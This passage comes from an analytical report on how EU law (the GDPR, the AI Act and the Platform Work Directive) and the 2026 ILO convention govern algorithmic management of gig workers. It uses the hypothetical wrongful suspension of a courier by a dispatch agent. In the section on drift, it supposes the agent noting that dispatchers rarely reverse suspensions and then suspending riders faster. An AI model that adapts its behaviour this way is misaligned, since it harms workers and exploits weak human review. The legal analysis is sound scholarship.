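| System provider (the software company) | The agent's built-in instructions, tools and test results | The agent's design and limits | Usually a processor; a controller if it uses riders' data for its own purposes | For high-risk systems: risk management, logging, design for oversight, instructions for use |
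| Deployer (the delivery firm) | Marta, her orders, its own settings | Settings, permissions, the suspension itself | Controller | Article 26: follow the instructions, appoint overseers, keep logs, inform workers |
| User (the dispatcher) | What happened that evening | One case, if the firm allows it | Acts under the firm's authority | No separate duties |
| Tool owner (the mapping service) | How accurate its positions are | Its own service | Processor, or a controller for its own uses | None of the main roles |

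*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built on another company's model as two regulated objects under the AI Act, the model and the system, which may have different providers with different duties. Marta's agent would be a high-risk system because its purpose includes decisions about people's work. The Act's duties for such uses have not started yet, but the GDPR already applies to everyone in the table who handles her data.

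Each party down the chain receives less information about the system. Article 53 requires the model provider to describe the model's capabilities and limitations to the software company. The software company must write instructions for the delivery firm, which owes Marta an explanation. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the Article 53 documentation duty unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

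Under Article 25, if the firm took a general office assistant and set it up to suspend riders, it would turn an ordinary system into a high-risk one and become its provider, with all the duties in that row of the table. The original provider would then have to cooperate. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that, under the amended text, this means supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. But the original provider owes none of this if it clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use.

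This gives vendors a reason to exclude all high-risk uses and still sell to delivery firms. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would make that harder. They treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer would not help a vendor whose other materials indicate that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. A firm that ignores a genuine exclusion would still take on all of a provider's duties, with no right to the vendor's help. That is harsh on a small company but hard to call unfair.

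*Mind The Gap* (2026) argues that the line between provider and deployer breaks down when a deployer takes an open model, runs it in a loop and connects it to a live database. The Act covers this case, since a company that builds a system for its own use is both provider and deployer. The paper's practical complaint is sounder, because such a company takes on a provider's duties while knowing little about the model, and the open-source exemption may leave it without documentation.

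### Marta's suspension

At 7.40 on a Friday evening, the mapping service returns a ten-minute-old position for Marta. She has just confirmed a delivery three kilometres away. The agent compares the two, concludes that someone else is using her account and suspends it. Nobody at the firm reviews the case first.

The delivery firm must explain this to her. As the controller, it owes her the information about automated decisions that Uber owed its drivers, and later an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act. A useful answer would be that the agent relied on two positions that did not match, one of which was out of date. To give that answer, the firm needs the log of what the mapping service returned and what the agent did next. If the software company keeps that log, the firm's contract should entitle it to a copy, because the GDPR obliges a processor to help a controller answer such requests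 only with information it still has. After Foodinho, the firm is unlikely to be excused on the ground that its supplier runs the platform.

The firm is also responsible for the review. If it lets the dispatcher overrule the agent, the dispatcher can phone Marta, hear that she is outside the restaurant with her own phone, and lift the suspension. On the AP's view of Uber's temporary blocks, a later call does not excuse the suspension itself, so the firm also needs one of the exceptions in Article 22.

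The model provider may have processed Marta's courier number and two sets of coordinates, among millions of other requests, but it has no way to contact her. The mapping service knows that its data were late but not that anyone lost a shift because of it. The software company can explain how the agent treats conflicting positions, but it cannot tell whether Marta lent her phone to a friend.

The software company is better placed than the firm to prevent further wrongful suspensions. If the firm has 50 riders who each work five shifts a week, and the agent makes this mistake once in 2,000 shifts, the firm will see one wrongful suspension every eight weeks and may put it down to bad luck. Across 60 such customers, the same error rate produces seven or eight a week, which points to a defect. The company can fix it for all of them by making the agent check how old a position is, but it will see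 the pattern only if its customers report the errors or it monitors for them itself. The Act's monitoring rules for high-risk systems require deployers to pass on relevant information and providers to collect it.

Marta can claim compensation under the GDPR from the firm, and from the software company if it broke its duties as a processor. The AI Act gives her no right to sue, as Gardhouse and colleagues point out, so she can enforce it only indirectly, by complaining to an authority.

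### Could SCHUFA reach the model provider?

The Court of Justice treated SCHUFA's credit score as a decision because banks drew strongly on it. Marta's lawyer could argue that the delivery firm never questions the agent, so the software company made the decision to suspend her.

The argument would succeed for some suppliers. A software company might pool records from all its customers, calculate a fraud score for every courier in Italy and sell the scores to firms considering hiring those couriers. It would then be using couriers' data for its own business, as SCHUFA did with borrowers' data, and the judgment would apply almost unchanged.

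The safeguards in Article 22 bind controllers. SCHUFA was already a controller because it collected data and produced scores for its own purposes, so the Court only had to settle whether it had also made a decision. An ordinary software supplier that handles Marta's data solely on the firm's instructions is a processor, even if the agent's output counts as a decision. The same is true of the model provider, which did not choose the task either.

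Stretching the judgment to model providers would also force each provider to find out which of its customers' requests lead to decisions about people, who those people are and how heavily each customer relies on the answer. It could do that only by reading and keeping far more personal data than it needs to run the model. The Court reads Article 22 as a prohibition with exceptions, so the provider would need its own exception for each decision, and it has no contract with Marta and no consent from her.

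Marta could still be left unprotected between a firm and its suppliers, as the Court worried OQ could be between the bank and SCHUFA. The AI Act tries to close this gap by requiring companies to inform each other, but those duties help her only if the firm uses them. Regulators can also hold the deployer to its own duties even when the supplier won't cooperate, as the Garante did with Foodinho. A firm that expects this will hesitate to rent an agent whose logs it can't get. It has a better chance of negotiating access to the logs with the software company than with the provider of a leading model, because it has many more software companies to choose from.

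### Tools, drift and supervision

The Act's scheme is weakest for tool owners. Gardhouse and colleagues call them perhaps the hardest case of the "many-hands problem", in which responsibility, control and knowledge are spread so widely that nobody sees the whole risk. The Act mostly relies on written agreements between tool owners and the providers of high-risk systems. The EU's AI Office may draft voluntary model terms for these agreements, but Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that contracts alone will produce the cooperation needed. Marta's case supports this doubt, because a contract about the quality of the map data would probably not mention suspensions.

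Agents can also change while in use. The agent might save a note to itself that dispatchers rarely reverse suspensions on Friday evenings, and from then on suspend riders sooner. Under Article 25, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, but here neither company modified anything. The software company might say that it never planned for this behaviour, and the firm might say that it never touched the settings. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in untraceable ways cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. On that view, the software company should not have supplied an agent with such a memory for this job unless it could record and limit what the notes changed. That seems right, since only the software company could have built in the record.

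Nannini and colleagues found that by early 2026 the AI Office had published no specific guidance on agents or their use of tools, and the Commission's help desk described its own thinking as "only preliminary". They advise providers to start with a full inventory of the agent's external actions, the data that flow through it, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. For the dispatch agent, that inventory would have included "suspends riders on the basis of a third party's location data", which might have prompted someone to ask how old those data could be.

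The amendment of July 2026 settled part of the question of supervision. If one provider or corporate group develops both the model and the system built on it, the AI Office alone oversees that system, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). This arrangement is the closest to the platform cases because one group is behind both the model and the system. Marta's firm uses an agent from one company and a model from another, so a national market surveillance authority would be responsible for the agent, the AI Office for the model and the Garante for the firm's use of her data.

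## The Platform Work Directive and the ILO convention

The delivery firm in Florence that rents its dispatch agent also has to consider the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 on improving working conditions in platform work* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive. It covers companies that organise paid work at customers' request through a website or app and use automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them. According to its preamble, the duties stay with the company even if an outside supplier runs the software, so the firm could not blame its supplier if the agent suspended Marta. Many of the directive's rules resemble findings from the cases about riders and drivers, but the documents behind it show a looser connection than that resemblance suggests.

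### From court cases to a proposal

The European Commission published its *Proposal for a Directive on improving working conditions in platform work* on 9 December 2021. It had consulted unions, which wanted binding EU rules, and employers' organisations, which wanted countries to act individually and enforce the laws they already had. The proposal counts more than 100 court decisions and 15 administrative decisions on whether people working through platforms were employees, most of them in the workers' favour.

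The proposal would have presumed employment wherever a platform met at least two indicators of control. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2021) suggests several, including limits on pay, rules on how to treat customers and checks on the quality of the work. Spain's Glovo judgment had relied on all three. A footnote in the report explains that the final list would take account of existing case law, and Social Europe's *European Commission takes the lead in regulating platform work* traces the indicators to rulings by several courts, including the supreme courts of France, Germany and Spain.

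On algorithmic management, by contrast, the Commission argued that recent cases had exposed the limits of workers' rights under the GDPR, in particular the difficulty of deciding which algorithmic decisions affect a worker "significantly". It cited a review of national case law without naming any judgments, but its description fits the Amsterdam rulings of March 2021, in which drivers lost on ride matching and deactivation. Workers' defeats in data protection cases probably supported the argument for new legislation more than their victories did.

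The institutions took almost three years to agree. Digital Policy Alert's *Platform Work Directive including data protection for workers* dates their first provisional deal to 13 December 2023 and a second, reached after too few governments supported the first, to 8 February 2024. The second deal dropped the indicators, the part of the proposal that drew most on the national cases. Ministers accepted it in March 2024 without the backing of France or Germany. The final text presumes employment where facts indicate "direction and control" under national law, so each country keeps its own courts' test.

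The rules on algorithms mostly became stricter between the Commission's proposal and the final text. The Commission proposed giving a suspended worker written reasons and a review, and the final text also requires a human to take the decision. A list of banned data uses replaced a more general rule against collecting data that the contract did not require. But the time limit for a review grew from one week to two.

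### Decisions that software only supports

The Directive's most important change from the GDPR is that it defines automated decision-making systems as those that "take or support" decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, which is why Uber and its drivers argued for years over what the employees in Krakow had done. One driver lost in Amsterdam because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account. Under the Directive, he would have a right to written reasons and an explanation despite the interview, because software had flagged him.

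The decision must still "significantly affect" the person, but the Directive lists examples, including decisions on access to assignments, earnings and the price of individual jobs. A driver no longer has to prove that ride matching significantly affects him before he can learn how it works.

The other large change is that some of the algorithmic rules also cover the self-employed. Most EU labour law protects only workers, so the Commission based these rules partly on the treaty article on data protection, which covers everyone. British drivers had taken a similar route when they sued Uber for their data instead of their wages. Self-employed riders therefore get the bans on data use, the information about algorithms and the human decision on suspension, but not the health and safety rules or the right to consultation through representatives.

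Self-employed people who count as "business users" under a 2019 EU regulation on online marketplaces have no right to the Directive's explanation and review, and must rely on that regulation's own complaint procedures. Uber drivers are unlikely to be in this group, because the EU's Court of Justice classified Uber as a transport service in 2017, but a self-employed cleaner who finds households through a marketplace might be.

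### The chapter article by article

Article 7 prohibits platforms from using automated systems to:

- process data on a person's emotional or psychological state;
- process data about private conversations, including those with other workers and with representatives;
- collect data while the person is neither working nor offering to work;
- predict whether someone will exercise fundamental rights, such as joining a union or taking collective action;
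- infer characteristics such as ethnic origin, health, religion or trade union membership;
- identify someone by comparing their biometric data with a database.

Workers cannot waive these bans by consenting because, according to the preamble, people who depend on a platform rarely have a free choice. Marta's dispatch agent would break the first ban if it read her messages and noted that she sounded exhausted, even if the note got her a lighter workload that evening.

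The biometric ban does not cover selfie checks like Foodinho's, which compared a courier with her own earlier photograph, so whether a platform may use them still depends on other laws.

The ban on inferring health and union membership limits how a company can fix a ranking like Deliveroo's in Bologna. The company may not use software to work out from a rider's pattern of absences that she was ill or belongs to a union. If she tells the company that she was ill, it can still leave the absence out of her statistics.

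Article 8 treats all automated monitoring and decision-making by platforms as high-risk processing under the GDPR. Foodinho's argument that it needed no impact assessment because it did not profile riders would therefore fail. The company must also ask riders and their representatives for their views and give the finished assessment to workers' representatives.

Article 9 requires platforms to explain in writing which decisions their systems take or support, the main parameters and their relative importance, and the grounds for suspending an account. Marta would get a concise version by her first working day and could request a detailed one. Representatives would get the detailed version before the company starts using a system or makes changes that affect working conditions. Riders can also take their ratings to another platform. Most of the platforms and employers' organisations that the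 Commission consulted had called this technically unfeasible, and some platforms doubted that they could trust a competitor's ratings.

Article 10 requires platforms, together with workers' representatives, to evaluate at least every two years how their automated decisions affect people. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, the company must take steps to prevent it, which can mean changing or abandoning the system. Such an evaluation could have counted the Deliveroo riders who lost hours after a strike or an illness, a figure the judge in Bologna did not have. The company still evaluates itself, but the staff who do this work must have the authority to override the software, and the company may not punish them for using that authority.

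The same article requires a human being to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account. In 2022 Foodinho blocked 53,861 accounts in Italy, many of them automatically. Spending ten minutes reviewing each one would take about 9,000 hours a year, or the work of roughly six full-time employees. A company of that size can afford this, and there is a case for the expense. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a survey of platform workers in Texas in which nearly a third had lost access to an account through an algorithm at least once, and nearly half of those later cleared their names.

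But six employees could also spend the year approving whatever the software recommends. The Directive does not define how much a person must do for a decision to count as human, so courts will probably have to borrow the test from the GDPR cases. They should have better evidence, because Article 11 requires the company to send written reasons no later than the day a suspension takes effect. Uber could not produce a record of this kind for three of its drivers.

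It is also unclear what counts as restricting an account. The preamble includes limits on access to work assignments. A calendar that locks after a failed selfie check clearly qualifies. If being outranked by other riders also qualified, a person would have to approve every ranking, which makes little sense when Article 9 is plainly written on the assumption that software will allocate work. The hard case is a worker whose score falls until she gets no shifts. Wang (2026), in *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*, describes the same problem on freelance marketplaces, where workers stop receiving client invitations without any decision they can identify. Wang suggests that platforms keep records linking changes in a person's ranking to dates and to the work available at the time. Without these records, a reviewer could not tell whether a worker lost work because of a penalty or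 because less work was available.

Article 11 also entitles people to an explanation, a contact person who can discuss the facts, and a review with a written answer within two weeks of the request. The company must correct an unlawful decision within two weeks of taking it. If the company suspended Marta on 1 June and she asked for a review on 10 June, it could answer as late as 24 June, but it should have corrected an unlawful suspension by 15 June. If it can no longer correct the decision, for example because she has already lost a weekend's work, it must offer compensation.

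Articles 12 to 14 apply only to platform workers with an employment relationship. Article 12 forbids systems that put undue pressure on them or endanger their health. Articles 13 and 14 require the platform to consult the workers' representatives before it introduces or substantially changes a system, or to inform the workers directly if they have no representatives. The representatives can bring in an expert, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country has to pay for one. Spain's Riders' Law entitles works councils to information about algorithms but not to an expert paid for by the company.

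### Which rules came from the cases

In this table, a link is documented if the Directive or the Commission's papers mention the case or law. Otherwise, the case or law is only similar to the Directive.

| Rule | Earlier case or law | Link |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption of employment | Glovo and other rulings on employment status | Documented |
| Rights that cover decisions software only supports | Amsterdam rulings of March 2021 | Documented in general terms; the proposal mentions "recent court cases" |
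| Regular evaluation, including of equal treatment | Bologna ruling on Deliveroo | The impact assessment cites the ruling as evidence of a problem, not as a model |
| Information for representatives | Spain's Riders' Law | The impact assessment discusses the law, but not as a model |
| Relative importance of parameters | Amsterdam appeal ruling of April 2023 on weighting | Similar only |
| Compulsory impact assessment | The Garante's 2021 orders | Similar only |
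| No data collection outside work | The Garante's 2024 order on location tracking | Similar only; the order came after the Directive |
| Human decision on suspension | Amsterdam default judgment of 2021; AP's fine of 2026 | Similar only; the fine came after the Directive |
| Consultation of representatives | EU directive of 2002 on informing and consulting employees | Documented |

The impact assessment has an annex on court and administrative decisions, so the drafters knew the case law well. But they seem to have used it mainly to show that a law was necessary, and to have taken much of the content from existing EU legislation. For example, the 2019 regulation already made online marketplaces disclose the main parameters of their rankings and the reasons for their relative importance. Its wording is closer to the Directive's than anything the Amsterdam judges wrote, and it predates their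 ruling by four years.

The Commission was also interested in the Riders' Law partly because it worried that courts might strike down national rules like Spain's as obstacles to the EU's internal market. An EU labour law would remove that risk. Many of the other similarities probably arose because the Garante, the Dutch judges and the drafters all started from the GDPR.

### Four countries on time

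Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so, according to a count by the news site EUobserver cited in Haász (2026). About ten others had finished consultations or published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws on the employment status of platform workers, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the Directive. Spain is not among the four, despite its early Supreme Court ruling and Riders' Law. Simet and Bacciarelli report that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft, and that France's labour minister had said France would be late.

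The presumption of employment is the most likely reason for the delays. The Commission estimated that reclassifying workers could cost platforms up to €4.5 billion a year, but that the rights on algorithmic management would cost them little. Since both are in the same directive, a dispute about the presumption can also delay those rights. The final text let each country design the presumption for itself, so the argument moved from Brussels to the national capitals. France and Germany did not support the compromise and are now late. But opposition doesn't fully explain the delays, because Estonia also held out until March 2024 and still met the deadline.

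The delay matters because a directive binds governments, and workers generally cannot use it directly against a private company. A courier in Berlin can still use the GDPR, and German courts should interpret existing law in line with the Directive where they can. But if her platform suspends her automatically, she cannot sue it under Article 10 of the Directive. The Commission can take late governments to the Court of Justice, which in 2025 fined Germany €34 million for its delay in implementing a directive on whistleblowers.

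Critics disagree on whether the Directive does too much or too little. Most of the platforms and employers' organisations that the Commission consulted in 2021 thought the GDPR, the 2019 regulation and the coming AI Act were enough to regulate algorithmic management. Adigital, a Spanish association of digital companies, estimated that the Riders' Law would cost restaurants in Spain €250 million in its first year, or about 1% of their revenue. The Commission's assessment used that figure as its upper estimate of the harm to restaurants. Its lower estimate was about €40 million, or 0.16%, on the assumption that other delivery firms would replace much of the lost service.

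On the workers' side, the research project Fairwork objected that platforms had repeatedly changed their contracts and business models to avoid reclassification, and expected them to continue. Glovo's changes to its Spanish app in August 2021 support this. Dropping the indicators may help, because a company can't design its app to meet one of them and stop short of the second. But it also means that workers using the same app in different countries can be classified differently.

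### The ILO convention

On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency that sets labour standards, adopted the first global treaty on platform work. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to Co-op News' *International Labour Conference adopts first convention on decent work in the platform*. The treaty, the *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), covers workers whatever their employment status, including those in the informal economy, but countries may exclude limited categories after consultation.

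| | GDPR | Platform Work Directive | ILO convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which decisions | Based solely on automated processing | Taken or supported by software | "Generated" by an automated system |
| What workers learn in advance | The logic involved and likely consequences | Main parameters and their relative importance | That the company uses such systems, and how far they affect working conditions and access to work |
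| Reasons for a decision | On request | On request; automatic for suspensions and other serious decisions | On request, for significant decisions that harm the worker |
| Suspension | Software may decide under an exception, with human intervention on request | A human being must decide | Review on request, "as appropriate", with "appropriate human involvement" |

The convention is weaker than the Directive on every point compared. It refers to decisions that a system has "generated", which could revive the Krakow dispute because a platform can argue that an employee generated the decision and the software only advised. It also directs governments to protect platforms' commercially sensitive information but, unlike EU law, does not have judges weigh secrecy against a worker's need for an explanation. It does prohibit suspensions on discriminatory or otherwise unlawful grounds, whether or not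 software was involved.

The convention could still matter a great deal in countries without a law like the GDPR, where a suspended driver may have no right to an explanation. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) calls its adoption a major step for the rights of millions of workers. But the convention binds only countries that ratify it, and comes into force a year after the second ratification. Wang notes that no country had ratified it by early November 2026, so it cannot apply anywhere before November 2027.

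### Rules for every workplace

The Directive does not cover employers such as warehouses and banks. In 2021 the Commission justified this by calling algorithmic management a "quasi-specific" challenge of platform work, on the grounds that platforms automate nearly all their management and other companies only some of it. The evidence for this was thin. The Commission's own assessment estimated that between 72.5 and 101 million Europeans might already be exposed to some algorithmic process at work, compared with about 28 million who worked through platforms. Employers' representatives told the Commission that the practice was already spreading, and unions feared that it would.

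In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a general law on algorithmic management at work. Several of Parliament's requests repeat rules in the Platform Work Directive, including the ban on processing data about workers' emotional state and the requirement that a person decide on dismissals. The Commission may refuse but must give reasons. That month it also began consulting unions and employers on a planned "Quality Jobs Act", including on algorithmic management, and scheduled a proposal for the end of 2026. The European Commission's *Future of Work in Europe* sets out the general principle that algorithmic management must be transparent and subject to human oversight, but no EU statute yet extends the Directive's rules to all employers. Spain and Italy already require some disclosure outside the platform economy.

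An extension would give the driver in Zaragoza the right to learn how the language model arrived at his D, even if his manager had weighed the grade against other things. He lacks that right on the Amsterdam court's reading of the GDPR. However, the Platform Work Directive took almost exactly five years to go from the Commission's proposal to the deadline for national laws. On the same schedule, a proposal made in December 2026 would reach employers at the end of 2031.

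## How much general-purpose AI law took from the platform cases

The European Commission used rulings about riders and drivers mainly to show that platform workers needed a directive, and took much of the directive's content from existing EU law. A bolder claim is that the same rulings shaped the law on general-purpose AI, which includes the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models, its rules for high-risk systems built on them, the GDPR as regulators apply it to chatbots, and China's measures on generative AI.

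An influence is documented if a legal text refers to platform work or if people involved in the drafting have said what prompted a rule. Similar wording alone is weak evidence, because both rules may derive from the same earlier source.

### The older roots of Article 22

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions descend from a 1978 French law restricting decisions based on automated profiles. That law also gave people the right to know and contest the reasoning in automated processing when its results were used against them, much the same thing the drivers who sued Uber in 2020 wanted.

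The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive took up both ideas. Article 15 covered decisions based solely on automated processing that evaluated a person's "performance at work, creditworthiness, reliability, conduct" and similar aspects. Article 12 entitled people to learn the logic involved, "at least" for decisions of that kind. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal and its critic Metikoš disagreed over the words "at least in those cases", a qualification that dates from the directive.

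Concern about empty human review predates the platform cases. In 1992, in explaining a draft of the Data Protection Directive, the European Commission warned that people may give too much weight to a computer's apparently objective result and give up their own responsibility. European data protection regulators set their standard for meaningful review in 2018, before Uber described its Krakow team to any judge. The Amsterdam judges added a rule about proof by requiring Uber to substantiate its claim that employees had intervened.

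Courts had also examined public authorities' software before they examined Uber's. Biber discusses the Amsterdam rulings alongside such cases. Italy's highest administrative court ruled in April 2019 on software that assigned teachers to schools. In February 2020 a court in The Hague objected that citizens could not foresee or guard against a welfare fraud system's intrusion into their private lives.

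The EU's Court of Justice developed its own doctrine in credit-scoring cases. The Advocate General, who advises the Court, gave his opinion in SCHUFA on 16 March 2023, 19 days before the Amsterdam appeal rulings. The Court's later judgment on explanation also concerned a credit agency. Its judgments bind national courts in cases about both platforms and chatbots, while the Amsterdam rulings don't bind courts in other countries. An applicant rejected by a language model in Lisbon would therefore rely on the two credit agency judgments before any case about drivers.

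### How workers got into the AI Act

The AI Act took six years to develop, counting from the Commission's first policy paper, and several platform rulings appeared during that time.

| Stage | What it contained on work | Platform decisions by then |
|---|---|---|
| White Paper, February 2020 | Uses that affect workers' rights as an example of high risk | Mostly on employment status |
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | A list of high-risk uses at work | Also Glovo in Spain, Deliveroo in Bologna and the first Amsterdam rulings |
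| Parliament's position, June 2023 | Also a right to an explanation and consultation of workers' representatives | Also the Garante's first fines and the Amsterdam appeal rulings |
| Adopted text, June 2024 | An explanation (Article 86) and information for workers (Article 26(7)) | Also the Palermo rulings on Foodinho |

Kelly-Lyth's *The AI Act and Algorithmic Management* traces how the Commission's thinking changed. The Commission's 2018 communication on AI dealt with lost jobs and missing skills. By its 2020 White Paper, it also recognised that software was taking over managers' functions, and wanted stricter rules for such software. Spain's Supreme Court ruled on Glovo seven months later, and the Garante first fined a delivery platform the following year. The decision to treat worker management as high-risk therefore cannot have come from those cases, although drafters may have known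 about the earlier disputes over employment status.

One addition to the AI Act has a documented connection to platform work. De Stefano (2021), in *The EU Proposed Regulation on AI*, compared a leaked draft of the Act with the published proposal and found that the Commission had added references to self-employed people and platform workers. In the adopted Act, *Recital 57* includes people who provide services through platforms, "as referred to in the Commission Work Programme 2021". According to a European Commission (2021) consultation paper, this programme announced the initiative on platform workers, which became the Platform Work Directive. The platform cases helped to justify that initiative, so one phrase in the AI Act's preamble can be traced indirectly to them.

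The AI Act's final list of high-risk uses is narrower than the case law in one respect. The 2021 proposal covered all systems for "task allocation", but the Act covers them only if they allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits. Before the Act was adopted, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had treated ride assignment as a series of automated decisions about drivers. Under that reading, a system that sends each order to the nearest rider could fall under Article 22 of the GDPR without being high-risk under the Act.

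The European Commission's later explanations of the list come closer to the cases. *Employment*, a page of the Commission's help desk for the Act, describes a ride-hailing company whose software pays drivers less if passengers rate them poorly. People nominally supervise the software, but appeals rarely change anything. Another example is a tutoring platform that suspends teachers whose score stays below 4 out of 5 for three weeks and later closes their accounts. The Commission counts this as "termination" because the teachers can no longer get work. These examples are very similar to the facts of the Uber litigation, but the page names no judgments, so they show only a resemblance. The Commission's examples of systems outside the list include one that suggests delivery areas to couriers.

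The Act adopts the GDPR's definition of profiling by reference and provides that a system on the high-risk list always counts as high-risk if it profiles people, even if it would otherwise qualify for an exemption. The platform cases will help in applying this rule, though it did not come from them. For example, a company could argue that its rider score only performs a narrow procedural task. The Garante's finding that Foodinho's score evaluated performance, reliability and behaviour would be a strong reply.

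### A framework borrowed from product safety

Much of the rest of the high-risk regime comes from the law on toys, medical devices and electrical equipment. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, draw up technical documentation and attach the CE marking also used on those products. Vendors of worker-management software may carry out this assessment themselves.

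Kelly-Lyth points out that the 2021 proposal was almost a mirror image of the GDPR because it put most of the duties on the vendor instead of the employer. The drafters could learn little about that division from the platform cases because Uber built its own software. Yusifli argues that a framework focused on product safety does not adequately address the imbalance of power between employer and worker. That imbalance was the central concern of the Glovo and Uber rulings on employment status.

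Human oversight also has a different history from human review. An expert group appointed by the Commission made "human agency and oversight" the first requirement in its ethics guidelines of April 2019, before Spain's Glovo judgment and the Italian decisions on Deliveroo and Foodinho. The leaked draft of the AI Act would have allowed overseers to decide against using a system "without any reason to fear negative consequences". The Commission removed those words before publishing the proposal, which dismayed De Stefano because an employer can discipline a supervisor who overrules the software. The Platform Work Directive later gave such staff that protection.

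The Act's prohibitions owe little to the platform cases either. According to CDT Europe's *AI at Work* (2025), the only prohibition that explicitly concerns employment is the ban on emotion recognition in the workplace, which was not an issue in the main platform rulings.

### The rights that Parliament wanted

The 2021 proposal gave the people affected by AI systems no rights of their own. Kelly-Lyth contrasted this with the GDPR, which had just enabled Uber and Ola drivers to demand information, and suggested giving workers access to the technical documentation. In November 2021 more than 100 civil society organisations asked the legislators to give affected people rights. Metikoš was still criticising the gap in June 2023, and noted that a Brazilian draft AI law included such rights.

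That same month the European Parliament adopted a position that included a right to an explanation. The final version, Article 86, applies when a deployer takes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a listed high-risk system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

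Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated. The driver in Zaragoza whose manager weighed the language model's D against other things could therefore ask for an explanation, although the manager might satisfy the law without showing how the model arrived at the grade. Here Article 86 goes beyond the GDPR right as the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had interpreted it two months before Parliament's vote. The timing suggests that the ruling may have influenced Article 86, but it cannot have started the process, because members of Parliament had been working on remedies for affected people since 2022. There is better evidence that critics used the earlier Amsterdam cases to argue that the proposal was deficient. Article 86 takes its phrase about legal or similarly significant effects from Article 22 of the GDPR.

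Article 26(7) requires employers to tell workers and their representatives about high-risk systems. Parliament wanted employers to consult the representatives with a view to reaching an agreement, under the EU's 2002 directive on informing and consulting employees, but governments accepted only a duty to inform. The model was again older EU labour law. The Spanish Riders' Law came up in the debate because De Stefano feared that the Act would override stronger national rules and cited Spain's new right to information about algorithms as an example. The final Act leaves such rules in place.

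None of these rights has been tested. The duties for listed uses, including worker management, begin on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as machinery begin on 2 August 2028. Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect before then. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) leave the details of the Article 86 right to another set of guidelines.

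### The duties of model providers

The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models, which has applied since August 2025, has the weakest connection to riders and drivers. The 2021 proposal classified AI systems by their intended purpose, which made it hard to classify a model without one. In November 2021, a draft from the Slovenian presidency of the Council would have left general-purpose systems largely outside the Act.

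The governments changed course in December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Their new position would have applied the high-risk requirements, in a form adapted by the Commission, to general-purpose systems that customers might use for high-risk purposes. This was the most plausible way for rules shaped by platform work to reach model providers. Managing workers is a high-risk purpose, so a company whose model could grade drivers would have had to meet requirements partly designed for software that grades them.

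Parliament preferred separate duties for foundation models. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for them and proposed codes of conduct instead. The compromise of December 2023 contains both binding duties and a code. Its main provisions have other origins:

- **Article 53** requires technical documentation for regulators, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. Product safety law supplied the first of these. The second exists because a company can't meet its own duties without understanding the model inside its system.
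- **Article 55** covers models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes where training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Their providers must test the models, including by attacking them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how providers can comply. Independent experts drafted it with contributions from about 1,000 participants. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter calls for providers of the most powerful models to set risk thresholds, test against them and add safeguards as capabilities grow. It focuses on weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar frameworks in 2023 and 2024, so the laboratories' own practice is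 the obvious model for this chapter.

Article 53 and the explanations that Uber owed its drivers are both about transparency, but a model provider's documentation goes to regulators and other companies. Marta could not use Article 53 to ask the provider of her dispatch agent's model for anything. The drafters of this chapter were concerned with the company that buys a model, whose interests differ from those of a rider whom the software suspends.

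### From Foodinho to ChatGPT

The GDPR offers a more direct connection, because the Garante, the regulator that first fined Foodinho, was also the first to act against ChatGPT. On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It suspended the ban on 11 April in return for a list of measures, including a public information campaign. Two days later, the European Data Protection Board set up a task force on ChatGPT.

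On 2 November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, the first such fine on a developer of generative AI under EU data protection rules, according to Newman (2026), in *OpenAI sees Italian court overturn €15m GDPR decision*. Eleven days later it ordered its second fine against Foodinho. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) lists what the Garante had accused OpenAI of:

- failing to notify it of the data breach;
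- failing to identify a legal basis for training the models before using people's data;
- giving inadequate information in its privacy policy;
- having no system to check users' ages;
- failing to run the information campaign.

The first Foodinho decision also concerned transparency and data protection by design, but those duties apply to any company that handles personal data. Article 22 is missing from the list, as are profiling, explanation and human review, the concepts on which the platform cases offered the most guidance. The Garante's experience with delivery apps may have made it quicker to act, but the accusations did not depend on it.

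OpenAI challenged the fine in Rome, arguing that the Garante had no power to impose it. The company had no establishment in the EU when ChatGPT was released, so any national authority could act. On 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante formally opened its case, the Irish authority confirmed that it was now the lead regulator because OpenAI had an Irish subsidiary. The Garante referred the continuing violations to the Irish authority and kept those it considered complete before that date.

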